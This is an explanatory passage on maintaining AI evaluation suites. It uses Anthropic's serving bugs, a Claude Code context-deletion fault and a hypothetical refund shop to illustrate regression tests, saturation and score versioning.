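On August 5, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

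On August 25, a faulty setting made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious mistakes in code. Around the same time, a change to the software that chooses each word exposed a bug that sometimes excluded the most likely word.

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these didn't reveal the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a task. The tests were noisy, and the bugs had different symptoms on different systems. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

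The first bug would have been hard to detect simply because it affected so few requests. A fault that ruins 0.8% of requests lowers the average score by at most 0.8 points. If scores varied as much as they did in the refund shop's earlier comparison, reliably detecting a drop that small would take about 12,000 tasks. Tests aimed at the symptom can be much smaller. For example, a program can search English replies for Thai characters without any statistics. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

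Another Claude Code fault, from March 2026, shows why a test's starting conditions matter. Anthropic meant to delete an agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful. The change passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. A suite in which every trial starts a new conversation would never trigger this bug. The refund shop should include a few tasks in which a customer comes back the next day.

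### Keeping the suite current

A suite also loses value as the product improves. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests contain tasks the system still struggles with, so they should start with a low pass rate. Regression tests check that the system can still do what it could do before, so their pass rate should stay near 100%. When the system consistently passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression suite.

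For example, the refund shop could move a task to the regression suite once the assistant has passed all five trials in each of its last three versions. It will still fail occasionally. If the suite has 100 tasks and the assistant passes each 99% of the time, four or more failures will occur by chance in about 2% of runs, or roughly once a year with weekly tests. Four failures is therefore a reasonable threshold for an alarm.

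A suite is saturated when systems pass nearly every solvable task, so further improvements no longer show in the score. Anthropic says the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests, which gave the model a single attempt, did not capture its gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests. Good tasks can take a while to saturate. Burnham points out that GPQA, released in late 2023, lasted about two years, even though models that reason step by step arrived during that time. He adds that a saturated benchmark is still informative because it shows what models can now do.

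New failures from complaints, transcripts and live samples should replace the tasks that have become easy. Replacing tasks changes the score even if the product stays the same. Suppose the refund assistant passes 172 of 200 tasks, or 86%, including 80 that it always passes. If the shop moves those 80 to the regression suite, the assistant passes 92 of the remaining 120, or 77%. If the shop then adds 30 recent failures and the assistant passes six of them, the score is 98 out of 150, or 65%. A manager who saw only the first and last scores would think the assistant had become much worse.

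The shop should therefore number each edition of the suite and run the previous assistant on the new edition, as it would after correcting an answer key. It should also record which tasks, answer keys, rubric, judge, instructions and model produced each score.

Subtracting a fixed number of points from old scores doesn't convert them to a new version's scale. Cognition published scores for eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 fell by 9.1 points, from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell by 26.5, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth. If a provider has withdrawn an old model, the shop can't run it on new tasks, but it can still regrade the saved transcripts and compare the versions on the tasks both editions share.

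Someone has to be responsible for this work. Anthropic found it worked best for a dedicated team to own the testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. It also encourages salespeople and customer-support staff to contribute. In the refund shop, a developer could maintain the testing software, and the person in charge of the refund policy could approve the answer keys. Whoever changes the policy should have to update the affected tasks before the new rules take effect.

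The shop should also decide in advance how it will respond to each result. For example, if the measured rate of wrong payouts rises above 8%, the person in charge of the policy switches off automatic payments that day, and staff approve every refund until the developer has found the cause.
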